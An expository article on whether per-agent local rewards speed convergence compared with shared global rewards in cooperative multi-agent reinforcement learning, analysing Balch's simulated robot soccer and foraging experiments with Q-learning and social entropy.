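# Local and Global Reward in Multi-Agent Learning: Do Per-Agent Rewards Speed Convergence?

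## Local reward, global reward and the argument that local is faster

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment. An agent is a program, or a robot running one, that observes its surroundings and chooses actions, such as a rover collecting rock samples, a router forwarding internet traffic, or a player in a simulated soccer match. After acting, it receives a number, called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more. When the agents form a team, the designer has to decide what the reward measures. A local reward measures what the individual agent achieved, while a global reward, or team reward, measures what the whole team achieved and is the same for every agent.

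The claim that local reward is faster goes back to the late 1990s, when the roboticist Tucker Balch ran learning experiments with teams of robots under both kinds of reward. Panait and Luke's survey *Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* reports Balch's position that local reward leads to faster learning, but not necessarily to better results. This position involves a question of information, whether a signal about its own results lets an agent learn sooner, and a question of incentive, whether agents that each pursue their own reward end up serving the team. The two questions are separate because an agent can quickly learn behavior that works against its team.

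### Policies, Q-learning and independent learners

An agent learns a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each situation. Because an agent usually sees only part of the world, Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, defines a policy in general as a mapping from the agent's own history of actions and observations to an action, or to a probability for each action. The team's joint policy is the collection of its agents' policies.

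Q-learning is among the simplest ways to learn a policy, and much of the early work on robot teams relied on it. The agent keeps a table with one entry, *Q(s, a)*, for each situation *s* and action *a*. The entry estimates how much reward will follow, now and later, if the agent takes *a* in *s* and acts well from then on. After each step the agent corrects the entry it has just used:

$$Q_{\text{new}}(s,a) = Q_{\text{old}}(s,a) + \alpha\,\delta, \qquad \text{where} \quad \delta = r + \gamma \max_{b} Q_{\text{old}}(s',b) - Q_{\text{old}}(s,a)$$

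Here *r* is the reward just received, *s′* is the new situation, and *b* ranges over the actions available there. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. δ is the gap between the agent's new estimate of future reward, based on *r* and *s′*, and its old one. The learning rate α, also between 0 and 1, sets how much of that gap the agent closes in one step. The agent usually picks the action with the highest entry and occasionally tries another.

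Watkins and Dayan (1992) proved in *Q-Learning* that the table converges to the correct values with probability 1. The proof requires that rewards are bounded, that the learning rate shrinks in a suitable way, and that every action is tried infinitely often in every situation. It also requires that the rules of the world don't change, so that the average reward for an action depends only on the situation and the action.

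Adding a second learner violates that last condition. In *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, Claus and Boutilier (1998) gave the name independent learners to agents that each run ordinary Q-learning on their own actions and ignore everyone else's. Each agent treats its teammates as part of the environment, so the environment changes as they learn and the 1992 theorem no longer applies. Amato notes that independent Q-learning may fail to converge, and that the conditions under which it would converge are still an open question, although the method can perform well in practice.

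An independent learner has access only to its own observations, its own action and a single scalar reward. It can learn about its effect on the team only from these, so what the reward measures matters a great deal.

### The two rewards in symbols

Write *r<sub>i</sub>* for what agent *i* achieves on its own account at a given step. Under local reward, agent *i* receives *r<sub>i</sub>*. Under global reward, every agent receives the same quantity *G*. In the simplest case, the one that Le and Ta (2026), in *Explicit Credit Assignment through Local Rewards and Dependence Graphs*, work with, the team's result is the sum of the individual ones:

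$$G = r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_n$$

A team's result, *G*, need not be the sum of its members' individual contributions. In soccer, a defender who never touched the ball may have contributed to a goal, and *G* is then some function of what all the players did.

*Adaptive reinforcement learning of multi-agent ethically-aligned behaviours* (2023) explains local reward with the example of litter collection, where each agent's reward is the number of pieces of waste that it personally took to the bin. If four agents bring in 5, 3, 2 and 0 pieces, those numbers are their local rewards. Under global reward, all four receive 10, including the one that brought in nothing. Some designers instead split the total equally, giving each agent 2.5, which changes the scale of the signal but adds no information.

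Designers cannot always choose between local and global reward. The survey *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that in many applications nobody can write down a sensible local reward. A global reward can also be hard to compute, and Panait and Luke give the example of foraging robots spread over a wide area, which may have no easy way to add up what the team has found.

### Which agent, and which action

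An agent that receives the 10 has to work out how much of it resulted from its own actions. This is the problem of structural credit assignment, working out which agent's actions caused the team's result. Temporal credit assignment is the problem of working out which earlier action caused a later reward. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) uses chess as a pure example of the temporal problem, because the player receives +1 for a win only at the end, though the last move alone did not earn it. Q-learning addresses the temporal problem through the term with γ, which passes value back from each situation to the one before it, but nothing in its update rule addresses the structural problem.

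Local reward removes the structural credit assignment problem but not the temporal one. A litter collector that earns its point only at the bin still has to learn that bending down twenty steps earlier helped earn it. *Reward Design in Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Packet Routing* (Mao, Gong and Xiao, 2020) notes that "credit assignment" can refer to either problem, which makes the distinction easy to lose in the literature. An early version of Panait and Luke's survey (2003) separates the two as "intra-agent" and "extra-agent" credit assignment.

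### Why local reward should be faster

The argument that local reward speeds learning is about signal and noise, and a small example can quantify it. In the example, *n* agents each flip a coin on every trial to choose between two actions. Each agent's right action adds 1 to the team total, and its other action adds nothing. The agents don't know at the start which action is right, and they can't see what the others chose.

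Under local reward, the agent receives 1 or 0 for its own choice. It can therefore learn which actions earn the reward by trying each one once, whether the team has four agents or a hundred.

Under global reward, the agent receives the total. Its own choice still changes that total by exactly 1, but so does each teammate's. Each teammate independently contributes 1 or 0 with equal chance, which adds a variance of 1/4, so the *n* − 1 teammates together add (*n* − 1)/4. With 100 agents, the teammates contribute 49.5 on average with a standard deviation of about 5, so the agent has to detect a difference of 1 against noise about five times as large.

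It can find the difference by averaging. Suppose it tries each action *m* times and compares the two average totals. The gap between those averages has a variance of (*n* − 1)/(2*m*), because each average contributes (*n* − 1)/(4*m*). If the agent wants the true gap of 1 to stand at least two standard errors clear of zero, then

$$1 \;\ge\; 2\sqrt{\frac{n-1}{2m}} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad m \;\ge\; 2(n-1)$$

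To separate its two actions by two standard errors, an agent must try each one 6 times in a team of four and 198 times in a team of 100. All the agents learn from the same trials, so the team of 100 needs about 400 trials in total. Each agent would still have a roughly 2 percent chance of ranking its actions wrongly, so about two agents in the team of 100 would prefer the worse action.

In the example, a Q-learning agent with a clean local signal can set the learning rate α to 1 and replace its old estimate after each reward. With a noisy global signal, it needs a small α so that its table averages over many trials, and a small α makes learning slow. Dividing the total by *n* before distributing it does not help, because this shrinks the difference and the noise by the same factor.

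The same arithmetic turns up in current work with large neural networks. Many of those systems use policy-gradient methods, which skip the table and nudge the policy's parameters in whatever direction the sampled rewards favour. Yang and Liu (2026), in *Descent-Guided Policy Gradient for Scalable Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, split the variance of one agent's estimated gradient under a shared reward into a part from its own exploration and a part from everyone else's:

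$$\text{variance} \;\approx\; \sigma^2_{\text{self}} + (N-1)\,\sigma^2_{\text{others}}$$

They then measured the variance in a one-step game where each of *N* agents places a unit of demand on one of *N* resources and all share the penalty for congestion. The variance rose from 8.9 with 5 agents to about 5,700 with 1,500 agents. Yang and Liu call this growth almost linear, though these two figures suggest it is slightly faster, since the number of agents grew 300-fold and the variance about 640-fold.

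The same argument applies to a single agent's decisions over time, because the agent's other decisions add noise to a shared reward just as teammates' decisions do. *Critical-State RL* (2026) considers an agent whose *K* decisions in an episode share a single reward. It derives that the number of samples needed grows in proportion to *K* when the decisions are independent and equally noisy.

### What the example takes for granted

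The coin-flip team is a friendly case for local reward, and each of its assumptions does some work.

In the coordination game that Claus and Boutilier study, the reward is not a sum of the agents' individual contributions. Two agents each choose between two actions, and both receive 10 if the choices match and 0 if they differ. Against a partner who picks at random, either action earns 5 on average, so no number of trials will show one to be better. There is also no local reward to switch to, since no part of the 10 can be attributed to either agent alone. The learners succeeded in this game because they stopped exploring at random. Each began to favour whichever action had happened to do slightly better, the partner's estimates moved in response, and the pair soon coordinated, settling on each of the two matching combinations in about half of the trials.

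Noise can grow even without strict additivity. In Yang and Liu's congestion game, the cost is quadratic, so one agent's effect depends on where the others went, but the variance still grew.

The simple calculation assumes that teammates keep acting at random, but real teammates learn. Suppose the other 99 agents improve from choosing correctly half the time to choosing correctly 90 percent of the time. The variance from each teammate falls from 0.25 to 0.09, but their average total rises from 49.5 to 89.1. An agent that tried one action mostly early and the other mostly late will credit the later action with up to 40 points of its teammates' progress, although its two actions differ by only 1 point. Giving more weight to recent trials limits this error, but the agent then averages over fewer trials and the noise returns. In the coin-flip team, local reward is unaffected by either the teammates'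 improvement or their noise, so on this point the simple calculation probably understates its advantage.

The argument depends most on the assumption that an agent's choice affects nobody else's results. Replacing *G* with *r<sub>i</sub>* removes all the other agents' rewards from agent *i*'s learning signal. In the example, those rewards are pure noise to agent *i*, so removing them loses no useful information. When agent *i* does affect its teammates, those rewards also contain the only evidence of that effect. Le and Ta explain in terms of gradients that learning from local reward treats the influence of each agent's policy on every other agent's reward as zero, whether or not it is.

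### The opposing concern

Local reward can speed up learning but lead agents to choose actions that harm the team. Suppose that in the coin-flip team, each agent's rewarding action still earns it 1 but also does 2 points of damage to the team that no agent's own reward includes. The team total now falls by 1 whenever an agent takes that action. An agent learning from local reward still needs only one try of each action, but it settles on the harmful one. Learning from global reward still takes 2(*n* − 1) tries of each action and leads the agent to the harmless one.

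Panait and Luke give a more concrete example of why an agent rewarded only for its own results has no reason to help others. Two foraging robots are each rewarded for how quickly they gather items, and a narrow bridge lies between the items and the place to deposit them. If both robots reach the bridge at once, neither gains by letting the other go first, because waiting would slow its own gathering and reduce its reward.

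*General Principles of Learning-Based Multi-Agent Systems* supports this with simulations of the bar problem, a standard test in which agents choose which nights of the week to attend a bar. It compares several rewards over 50 runs each. When the reward divided the proceeds among the agents, the group did very poorly and got worse as learning went on. In the version where only one night counted, every agent had an incentive to attend that night. The agents successfully learned to do so, which reduced the total they had to share.

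Mao and colleagues write that global reward may encourage lazy agents, while local reward produces selfish ones. The parallel is a little misleading because the two problems have different causes. The idle litter collector that receives 10 would receive 11 if it fetched one piece, so its incentive is right. It stays idle because it cannot distinguish that extra point from the variation its teammates cause. More trials or a cleaner signal can fix this lack of information. The robots at the bridge have a bad incentive, so more trials only confirm that yielding does not increase their own reward. Later researchers designed individual signals, such as difference rewards, to provide clean information without the bad incentive.

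### Three meanings of "faster"

"Local reward converges faster" can refer to at least three measurable things, and evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the others.

Faster convergence can mean that policies stop changing sooner. An experimenter can check this by watching the Q-tables until the agents' preferred actions no longer switch. This is convergence in the strict sense, and it doesn't guarantee that the policies are good. Claus and Boutilier also tested a game with two excellent joint choices, one mediocre joint choice, and a penalty when the agents aim for different excellent ones. When the penalty is 100, early random exploration makes both excellent choices look terrible, and the learners are virtually certain to converge on the mediocre one and stay there.

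"Faster" can mean that the team reaches a given score sooner. Designers usually care about this, but the score has to be the same for both rewards. Yang and Liu count the episodes until a method comes within 10 percent of its own final reward. Their proposed method needs fewer than 10 episodes on average with up to 1,500 agents. This count is a reasonable way to show that training time does not grow with the team, but it would mislead as a comparison between local and global reward, because a team that levels off early at a poor score would look fast.

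"Faster" can also mean that the number of trials needed grows more slowly as the team gets larger. In the coin-flip example, that number stays constant under local reward and grows linearly with team size under global reward. Bagnell and Ng proved a lower bound of this general kind in 2005. Le and Ta saw the pattern in a simulated task called Spread, where global reward did well with few agents but poorly with many, while local reward held up better. The difference in growth is hard to see in small teams, because with two agents the formula gives 2 tries of each action under global reward and 1 under local reward, a gap too small to detect in most experiments.

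In the coin-flip team, all three occur together, so they are easy to confuse. They don't have to occur together at the bridge, where both robots may settle early on pushing forward. Their policies then soon stop changing, but the robots never reach the delivery rate of a pair that takes turns.

The term "convergence rate" can also mislead. Mao and colleagues report convergence rates for a simulated packet-routing network. In the simplest layout, the rate is 30 percent under global reward and 50 percent under local reward. The term seems to mean the share of ten runs that converged at all. If so, three runs converged under global reward and five under local reward, which is weak evidence of any difference and doesn't show which converged faster.

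Interpreting any experiment in which local reward was faster therefore requires knowing which of these quantities it improved and whether the agents that learned sooner had learned what the team needed.

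## Balch's simulated soccer teams

In *Learning Roles* (1997), Balch compared local and global reward by having four learning robots play simulated soccer against a hand-coded team. Robots under local reward soon settled on fixed policies and lost, while those under global reward kept changing their policies and won.

### The game and the nine policies

Balch simplified the rules of soccer. The sidelines are walls, so the ball bounces back into play. Each goal spans the whole width of the field, and after a goal the ball returns immediately to the centre. A game ends when the two teams have scored a total of ten goals. A team's performance is its own goals minus its opponents', so a 6–4 win counts as +2.

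Each robot chooses among three ready-made skills:

- **Move to the ball:** the robot drives straight at the ball and knocks it away on contact.
- **Get behind the ball:** the robot goes to a point between the ball and its own goal, dodging the ball on the way.
- **Move to the back field:** the robot retreats to its own third of the field but is still drawn towards the ball.

Each robot chooses one of three skills based only on whether it is behind the ball. A policy assigns one skill to each case, so there are 3 × 3 = 9 possible policies and 9<sup>4</sup> = 6,561 possible teams of four. Each robot's Q-table has only six entries.

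The hand-coded team has three forwards and a goalkeeper. Any player in front of the ball gets behind it. Once behind it, a forward moves to the ball and the goalkeeper moves to the back field. These opponents never learn, and they have the same skills and perception as the learning robots. Any difference in the score therefore comes from the policies the robots learn.

Each robot chooses its skills without taking its teammates into account, so it cannot decide to hang back when another robot has already gone forward. The robots can therefore divide the work only by learning different policies. With richer perception, they could divide it even with identical policies. Amir, Bettini and Prorok (2025) found in *When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?* that the advantage of different policies disappeared when simulated agents could sense one another, because agents with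 identical policies could then act differently.

### Who gets the credit for a goal

The global reward at each time step *t* is:

$$R_{\text{global}}(t) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the team scores} \\ -1 & \text{if the opponent scores} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Under local reward, only the robot nearest the ball receives anything:

$$R_{\text{local}}(t) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the robot was closest to the ball when its team scored} \\ -1 & \text{if the robot was closest to the ball when the opponent scored} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

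"Closest" has to mean closest among the robot's own team, since one of the team's robots always gets the credit or the blame. Unless robots tie for closest, the four local rewards then add up to the global reward at every step. Over a whole game, the global rewards add up to the winning margin, which is Balch's measure of performance.

The two rewards also differ in how often they give a robot feedback. A game has ten goals, so each robot receives ten non-zero rewards per game under global reward. Under local reward, the four robots share those ten, an average of 2.5 each.

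### Scores, policy changes and roles

Every robot began with all its Q-values at zero and kept its Q-table from one game to the next. A run lasted 100 games, and Balch made ten runs with each reward, using different random seeds, for a total of 1,000 games per reward.

Balch tracked convergence by counting policy changes. A robot's policy changes when it starts to prefer a different skill in one of its two situations, such as getting behind the ball instead of moving to it.

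| | Local reward | Global reward |
|---|---|---|
| Average score against the hand-coded team | 4–6 | 6–4 |
| Policy changes per game after 100 games | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Policies learned | Four forwards, in all ten teams | One forward, one or two mid-backs and one or two goalkeepers, in all ten teams |
| Social entropy (variety of policies) | 0 | 1.5 |

Under local reward, the changes had fallen to one every 20 games, and they stopped when Balch extended a single run to 1,000 games. Under global reward, the changes became rarer at first but still occurred about once every four games at the end. Balch did not run a global team for longer and left open whether one would eventually settle.

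The forwards and goalkeepers that the robots learned to be have the same policies as the hand-coded ones. The mid-back is a new role, a robot that always gets behind the ball:

| Role | When in front of the ball | When behind the ball |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | Get behind the ball | Move to the ball |
| Goalkeeper | Get behind the ball | Move to the back field |
| Mid-back | Get behind the ball | Get behind the ball |

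All three roles have the same entry for a robot in front of the ball, so that half of the policy was the same under both rewards. The learned policies differed only in what a robot did when it was behind the ball.

The result on roles is very solid. If the type of reward had made no difference, the chance that the ten uniform teams out of twenty would be exactly the ten with local reward is 1 in 184,756. The scores are harder to judge because Balch gives only averages, with no spread across runs and no significance test. The robots also had perfect sensors. Balch had hoped to enter the learning team in the RoboCup-97 simulator league, but *Integrating Learning with Motor Schema-Based Control for a Robot Soccer Team* reports that there was no time to integrate the learning system and a non-learning version played instead.

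### Social entropy

Balch wanted a measure of variety finer than the labels "same" and "different". Social entropy, which Balch (2000), in *Hierarchic Social Entropy*, sets out in full, borrows the formula that Claude Shannon devised for the uncertainty of a message. Sort the robots into groups with identical policies, and let *p<sub>i</sub>* be the fraction of the team in group *i*. For *M* groups, the entropy is

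$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Each global-reward team had two robots in one role and one in each of the others, so the fractions are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4:

$$H = \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2 2 + \tfrac{1}{4}\log_2 4 + \tfrac{1}{4}\log_2 4 = 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.5$$

Four identical forwards form one group with fraction 1, and log<sub>2</sub> 1 is 0, so their entropy is 0. The hand-coded team splits into groups of three and one, which gives an entropy of 0.81. Four robots with four different policies would have the maximum entropy of 2.

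Balch chose this formula because of three properties. It varies smoothly with the fractions, it rises with the number of groups when the groups are equal in size, and the entropy of a combined society can be calculated from the entropies of its parts. Shannon proved that, except for the choice of unit, no other formula has all three. A simpler index, the chance that two members drawn at random differ, lacks the third property.

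The formula ignores how different the groups are. Any two roles in Balch's teams differ in only one of the two situations, but the entropy would still be 1.5 if they differed in both. Balch's hierarchic version corrects for this by setting a tolerance *h* between 0 and 1, grouping together robots whose policies differ by no more than *h*, and adding up the entropy over all values of *h*:

$$S = \int_0^1 H(h)\,dh$$

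Balch applied only the simple version to soccer, but the hierarchic version can be calculated too. If the two situations count equally, robots in different roles are 0.5 apart. The entropy is 1.5 for tolerances below 0.5 and 0 at 0.5 and above, so *S* is 0.75. If the three roles differed in both situations, *S* would be 1.5. *When is Routing Meaningful?* (2026) adapts the hierarchic version to groups of language-model agents.

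Neither version measures quality. Balch does not claim that variety is always desirable, and in Balch's later foraging experiments uniform teams did better.

### Why local reward produced four forwards

Balch attributes both results to the local reward. Policies converged quickly because each robot's rewards were closely related to its own actions. The team played badly, probably because defence matters in soccer and no robot had a reason to defend. A goalkeeper would be penalised whenever the opponent scored, and would be too far from the other goal to earn any credit.

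An example with invented numbers shows how strong this disincentive can be. Suppose that over some stretch of play the opponents score six times if a certain robot goes forward, and three times if it stays back as goalkeeper. If it goes forward, each of the four robots is equally likely to be nearest the ball when a goal is scored, so it receives −1.5 on average. If it stays back, it is nearest the ball for all three goals and receives −3. Local reward therefore favours going forward, even before counting any goals the robot might score there. Global reward gives the robot −6 for going forward and −3 for staying back, so it favours staying back.

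On these assumptions, a goalkeeper would have to prevent more than three-quarters of the opponents' goals before local reward made goalkeeping worthwhile for it. If a robot leaves its goal open, its teammates receive most of the penalty. Local rewards can therefore add up exactly to the team's result and still give each robot a reason to act in ways that worsen that result.

Balch's figures also allow a rough estimate of how much the lack of a goalkeeper hurt the local-reward team. Once its robots had all become forwards, the team differed from the hand-coded team only in having a fourth forward instead of a goalkeeper. Two identical teams would average 5–5 by symmetry. If the 4–6 average mostly reflects play after the robots had settled, that difference accounts for the average two-goal loss.

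Amir and colleagues' analysis of shared reward explains why dividing the work should help here. They consider agents that spread their effort over several tasks, and compare the best team of identical agents with the best team of agents free to differ. In one case, each agent picks a single task, each task needs only one agent, and the team's reward is the average over tasks. If the two tasks are attack and defence, identical agents complete one and get a reward of 1/2, while agents that split up complete both and get 1. In real soccer a second attacker also helps, but goals scored and goals prevented both add to the winning margin, so the case is a reasonable first approximation. In tests on a simulated football drill where one agent has to score while the other blocks an opponent, their theory correctly predicted when different behaviour would help.

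Players can also all chase the ball under a shared reward. Bettini, Kortvelesy and Prorok (2024), in *The impact of behavioral diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, trained simulated soccer teams with a shared reward. When they forced every player to use the same policy, the most common outcome was the whole team chasing the ball. When they let five players differ by a controlled amount, one became a goalkeeper. In the version without kicking, these mixed teams averaged close to 1, the score for winning every match, compared with 0.75 for the uniform teams.

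Their results also suggest that global reward may not produce useful roles as dependably as it did for Balch. In the five-a-side game with kicking, players whose policies could differ without limit became extremely varied, learned slowly and failed at the task. Balch's robots chose from nine policies, all built from competent skills, while the five-a-side players had to learn their movements from scratch.

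### What the policy changes measure

Balch concludes that local reward "provides quicker learning" in this task. The evidence is the difference between 0.05 and 0.25 policy changes per game, which measures how stable the policies were. Stability is a poor guide to learning speed, because a robot that never learns, such as one on the hand-coded team, has a perfectly stable policy.

The number of rewards complicates the comparison further. Robots under global reward changed their policies five times as often, but they also received four times as many non-zero rewards. Their rate of policy changes per non-zero reward was therefore nearly the same as under local reward (0.025 versus 0.02), so the raw counts cannot show how much of the gap came from a cleaner signal. The number of rewards may not have caused the gap either, because Q-learning also updates its table on steps where the reward is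 zero.

The policies themselves are better evidence of a clean local signal. All 40 robots under local reward learned the same policy, from an average of about 250 non-zero rewards each, so they had clearly learned what the reward favoured. Balch's experiment doesn't show whether they learned this sooner than the other robots learned their own roles, because the paper doesn't report when either group first reached its final policies.

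The remaining changes under global reward were also narrow. In the teams that had not settled, Balch found that one robot kept alternating between goalkeeper and mid-back, both defensive roles. The other three robots were always a goalkeeper, a mid-back and a forward, so the team alternated between having two goalkeepers and one mid-back and having one goalkeeper and two mid-backs. Its entropy stayed at 1.5.

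The structural credit assignment problem may have kept the alternating robot from learning which role was better. Or the two roles may have been about equally good, so that the robot had nothing left to learn and small fluctuations in its table kept changing which role it ranked higher. Balch could have distinguished between these explanations by keeping the other three robots' behavior fixed and comparing the team's scores with the alternating robot in each role.

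Later work with neural networks confirms that policies can keep changing after performance levels off. *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (Schaul, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) measured how often the preferred action changed in agents learning to play Atari video games. In a typical run, one update changed the preferred action in about 10 percent of situations. Late in training, when scores had stopped improving, the figure was still about 5 percent. Changes were rarer with a learning method that widens the gap in estimated value between the best action and the runner-up, which fits the idea that near-ties make preferences flip. However, neural networks seem to be the main cause of changes this frequent, and the researchers found very little change in some classic table-based methods. The study does not explain what Balch's robot was doing.

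The scores are more direct evidence of learning speed, and they show instead that teams under global reward needed fewer games to match the hand-coded team. Their 6–4 average covers all 100 games, including the early ones when the robots knew nothing. If a team lost its first 20 games by 4–6, it must have averaged 6.5–3.5 over the other 80 to finish at 6–4. Teams under global reward therefore overtook the hand-coded team early enough to have a clear advantage over the whole run. Teams under local reward lost on average over the same number of games, and with four forwards they probably never drew level for long.

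Local reward may still have been ahead briefly at the start. Its teams could have reached their modest level of play within ten games, while the other teams were still playing at random. Balch recorded the score after every game, but the published averages don't show whether this happened.

Balch recognised that "convergence is not a requirement for good performance". *Hierarchic Social Entropy* reports the experiment's scores as +2.0 and −2.0, and concludes that global reward gave better performance and greater variety. It leaves out the policy-change figures and makes no claim about speed.

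### A local reward that pays for defence

Balch's global reward encourages defence, but this particular local reward discourages it, so the two differ in more than who receives them. The experiment therefore cannot show whether the locally rewarded teams lost because their reward was local or because it did not reward defence.

A local reward that also rewarded defence would have shown whether the original defeat happened because the reward was local or because it left defence out. Balch could have kept the rule for goals and added a point for any robot that blocked a shot. The signal would still have depended mostly on the robot's own actions, but a goalkeeper could have earned something. If the robots had then divided into roles and won, the omission would have explained the defeat. Balch could then also have compared learning speed properly, by counting how many games each kind of team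 needed to match the hand-coded one.

Such a reward might not have worked. If a block was worth too little, all the robots would still have gone forward, and if it was worth too much, several might have crowded into the goal. Crowding partly limits itself, because a second goalkeeper has fewer shots left to block and earns less than the first. A robot might also have learned to let opponents shoot so that it could collect points for blocking, in which case the team would again have lost because of a bad incentive.

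There is some evidence from a different task that local reward can support specialised roles when every role receives it. In *Emergent Specialization in Swarm Systems* (2002), Li, Martinoli and Abu-Mostafa simulated robots that had to work in pairs to pull sticks out of the ground, and gave local reward to both partners. In most cases the robots specialised, with some waiting a long time for help and others a short time, and the teams did about as well as under global reward.

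## Balch's foraging robots

Balch also compared local and global reward on a task in which robots collect coloured objects and sort them into bins. This time local reward did better. Teams under local reward delivered as many objects as the best of three hand-coded teams, while teams under global reward delivered fewer. Balch first reported the experiment in *Reward and Diversity in Multirobot Foraging* (1999) and returned to it a year later in *Hierarchic Social Entropy*.

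### Sorting red and blue objects

The simulated field measures 10 by 10 metres and holds 20 red objects, 20 blue objects and five obstacles of one square metre each. A team of one to eight robots has ten minutes to find objects, carry them home and drop each one in the bin of the same colour. The team's score is the number of correct deliveries. Balch compares the task to a janitor robot sorting glass, aluminium and paper for recycling.

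As in soccer, the robots start with ready-made skills and learn only when to use them. They have six: wandering, searching close to home, fetching a red object, fetching a blue one, heading for the red bin and heading for the blue one. Every skill includes steering around obstacles and other robots. A robot chooses among them using nine yes-or-no perceptions:

- whether it can see a red object, and whether it can see a blue one
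- whether it can see an object of either colour outside a three-metre zone around home (one perception per colour)
- whether its gripper holds a red object, and whether it holds a blue one
- whether it is near home, near the red bin, or near the blue bin (three perceptions)

To deliver one object, the robot has to make several correct choices in a row. It has to wander until it sees a red object, fetch it, head for the red bin, and switch back to wandering once it arrives, because wandering opens the gripper. If it starts wandering too soon, it drops the object before reaching the bin.

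The robots have far more to learn here than in soccer. Nine yes-or-no perceptions give 2<sup>9</sup> = 512 situations, and with six skills the Q-table has 3,072 entries, compared with six in soccer. Balch writes that there are "more than 3000 possible foraging policies", but that seems to be the number of table entries. There are 6<sup>512</sup> possible policies, a number with 399 digits. Most of the 512 situations can never occur, since a robot cannot be both at the red bin and far from home. If the gripper holds one object at a time, about 108 situations remain, so a robot still has around 650 entries to learn.

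For each of eight team sizes, Balch ran 300 trials in each of five randomly generated environments, or 12,000 trials for one kind of reward. All three kinds presumably took 36,000. The 300 trials in each environment appear to form one continuous course of training, because Balch plots the robots' progress against the trial number. If so, each combination of team size and reward rests on five independent courses of training, a much smaller sample than 12,000 trials suggests.

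### Three rewards

Under local reward, a robot receives a positive reward when it delivers an object. Under global reward, every robot receives one when any robot delivers an object, so the robots communicate their individual rewards to each other. The two rewards are identical when there is only one robot.

Both rewards are negative at every step without a delivery. Balch explains that Q-learning converges faster with negative rewards before the task is complete. This is probably because each such step lowers the table entry the robot has just used, so the robot turns sooner to skills it has tried less. The penalty is the same whatever the robot does before a delivery, so it does not change which policy earns the most.

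The third reward, shaped reward, is also given for intermediate steps, an idea Balch took from the roboticist Maja Matarić. A robot receives some reward for picking up an object and more for each step it carries the object towards the bin. It loses reward for dropping an object outside a bin or carrying it the wrong way. Matarić's scheme includes a penalty for getting in other robots' way, but Balch left it out because the skills already included avoidance.

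Shaped reward is also local, since it depends only on the robot's own actions. The experiment therefore compares two local rewards with one global reward. It does not include a global reward for intermediate steps.

### What the teams learned

| | Local reward | Global reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects delivered | As many as the best hand-coded team | Fewer | As many as the best hand-coded team |
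| How soon policies settled (teams of eight) | Good convergence | Good convergence | Fastest |
| Variety of policies | Usually in between | Highest | Lowest at all but one team size |

Balch published the scores as curves with 95 percent confidence intervals, without listing the numbers. The curves for local and shaped reward nearly coincide, and neither differs significantly from the hand-coded team's.

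Balch again measured convergence by counting policy changes, this time per trial, which shows only how stable the policies were.

The scores give better evidence about speed. Balch counted deliveries, and global reward is given for deliveries, so the robots under global reward had the right incentive. Their lower score therefore probably reflects how well they learned. By the end of training, the local-reward teams had reached scores that the global-reward teams had not reached in the same number of trials, so local reward was faster at reaching those scores. The published results don't show which reward was faster at reaching lower scores, because the global-reward teams might have improved quickly at first and then levelled off.

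Structural credit assignment is a plausible cause of the shortfall. In a team of eight equally productive robots, each robot makes only one in eight of the deliveries that earn it a positive global reward. The other seven rewards reinforce whatever it was doing at the time. If it drops a red object in the open just as a teammate makes a delivery, its table entry for dropping the object goes up.

Such errors should average out if a robot keeps trying all its skills, so longer training might have narrowed the gap. But the global-reward teams' policies had largely stopped changing, which suggests that they had settled on worse choices. Balch does not report a longer run that would show whether the gap would narrow.

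### Why the most varied teams did worst

To compare robots with so many possible policies, Balch used the hierarchic version of social entropy. The difference between robots *a* and *b* is

$$D(a,b) = \sum_i \frac{p_a(i) + p_b(i)}{2}\, d_i$$

Here *p<sub>a</sub>(i)* is the share of time robot *a* spends in situation *i*, and *d<sub>i</sub>* is 1 if the two robots choose different skills there and 0 if they choose the same one. A disagreement in a common situation therefore counts more than one in a rare situation.

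Teams given a global reward were the most varied at every size from two robots up. Across the experiment, the rankings for variety and performance had a correlation of −0.96, and Balch puts the probability of getting such a result by chance at 0.000028.

This correlation does not show that variety made the teams worse, because the reward influenced both variety and performance, and the teams had only three kinds of reward. The soccer robots began with identical tables of zeros, so any differences between them had to develop during play, but the foraging robots began with random tables, which made each team as varied as it could be. Learning then made the foraging robots more alike, so a team that learned less would have kept more of its original variety and also delivered fewer objects.

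Balch's own explanation fits this account. Robots rewarded for their own actions tend to find the same choices rewarding, so their policies grow alike. Shaped reward guides them even more uniformly. The formula's weighting limits the effect of leftover randomness in situations robots rarely meet, but it does not remove random choices that persist in common ones.

Hand-coded teams provide cleaner evidence because they involve no learning. In a separate study, Balch compared two varied foraging strategies with a uniform one, and the uniform one did best. Balch also cites work by Dani Goldberg and Matarić on two ways of dividing the job. In one, robots had fixed ranks, and higher-ranked robots delivered first. In the other, most robots left their objects at the edge of the home zone, and a single robot carried them in. Uniform teams outperformed both. On tasks like these, variety seems to bring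 little benefit even when a designer chooses the roles.

### The trials on real robots

Balch tested the learned policies on Nomad 150 robots, which are small and wheeled. The laboratory field measured 5 by 10 metres and held 20 objects, the same density as in the simulation, but no obstacles. Balch first ran a ten-minute trial with random policies, then moved the robots' Q-tables to the simulator for 300 training trials under local reward, and returned them to the robots for another ten-minute trial. Balch repeated this five times with one robot and five times with two.

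| | Deliveries before training | Deliveries after training | Average after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| One robot | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 9, 10, 8, 7, 8 | 8.4 |
| Two robots | 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 | 15, 15, 16, 14, 13 | 14.6 |

The trials confirm that policies learned in simulation work on physical robots. Balch used only local reward in these trials, so they do not test the ranking of the rewards.

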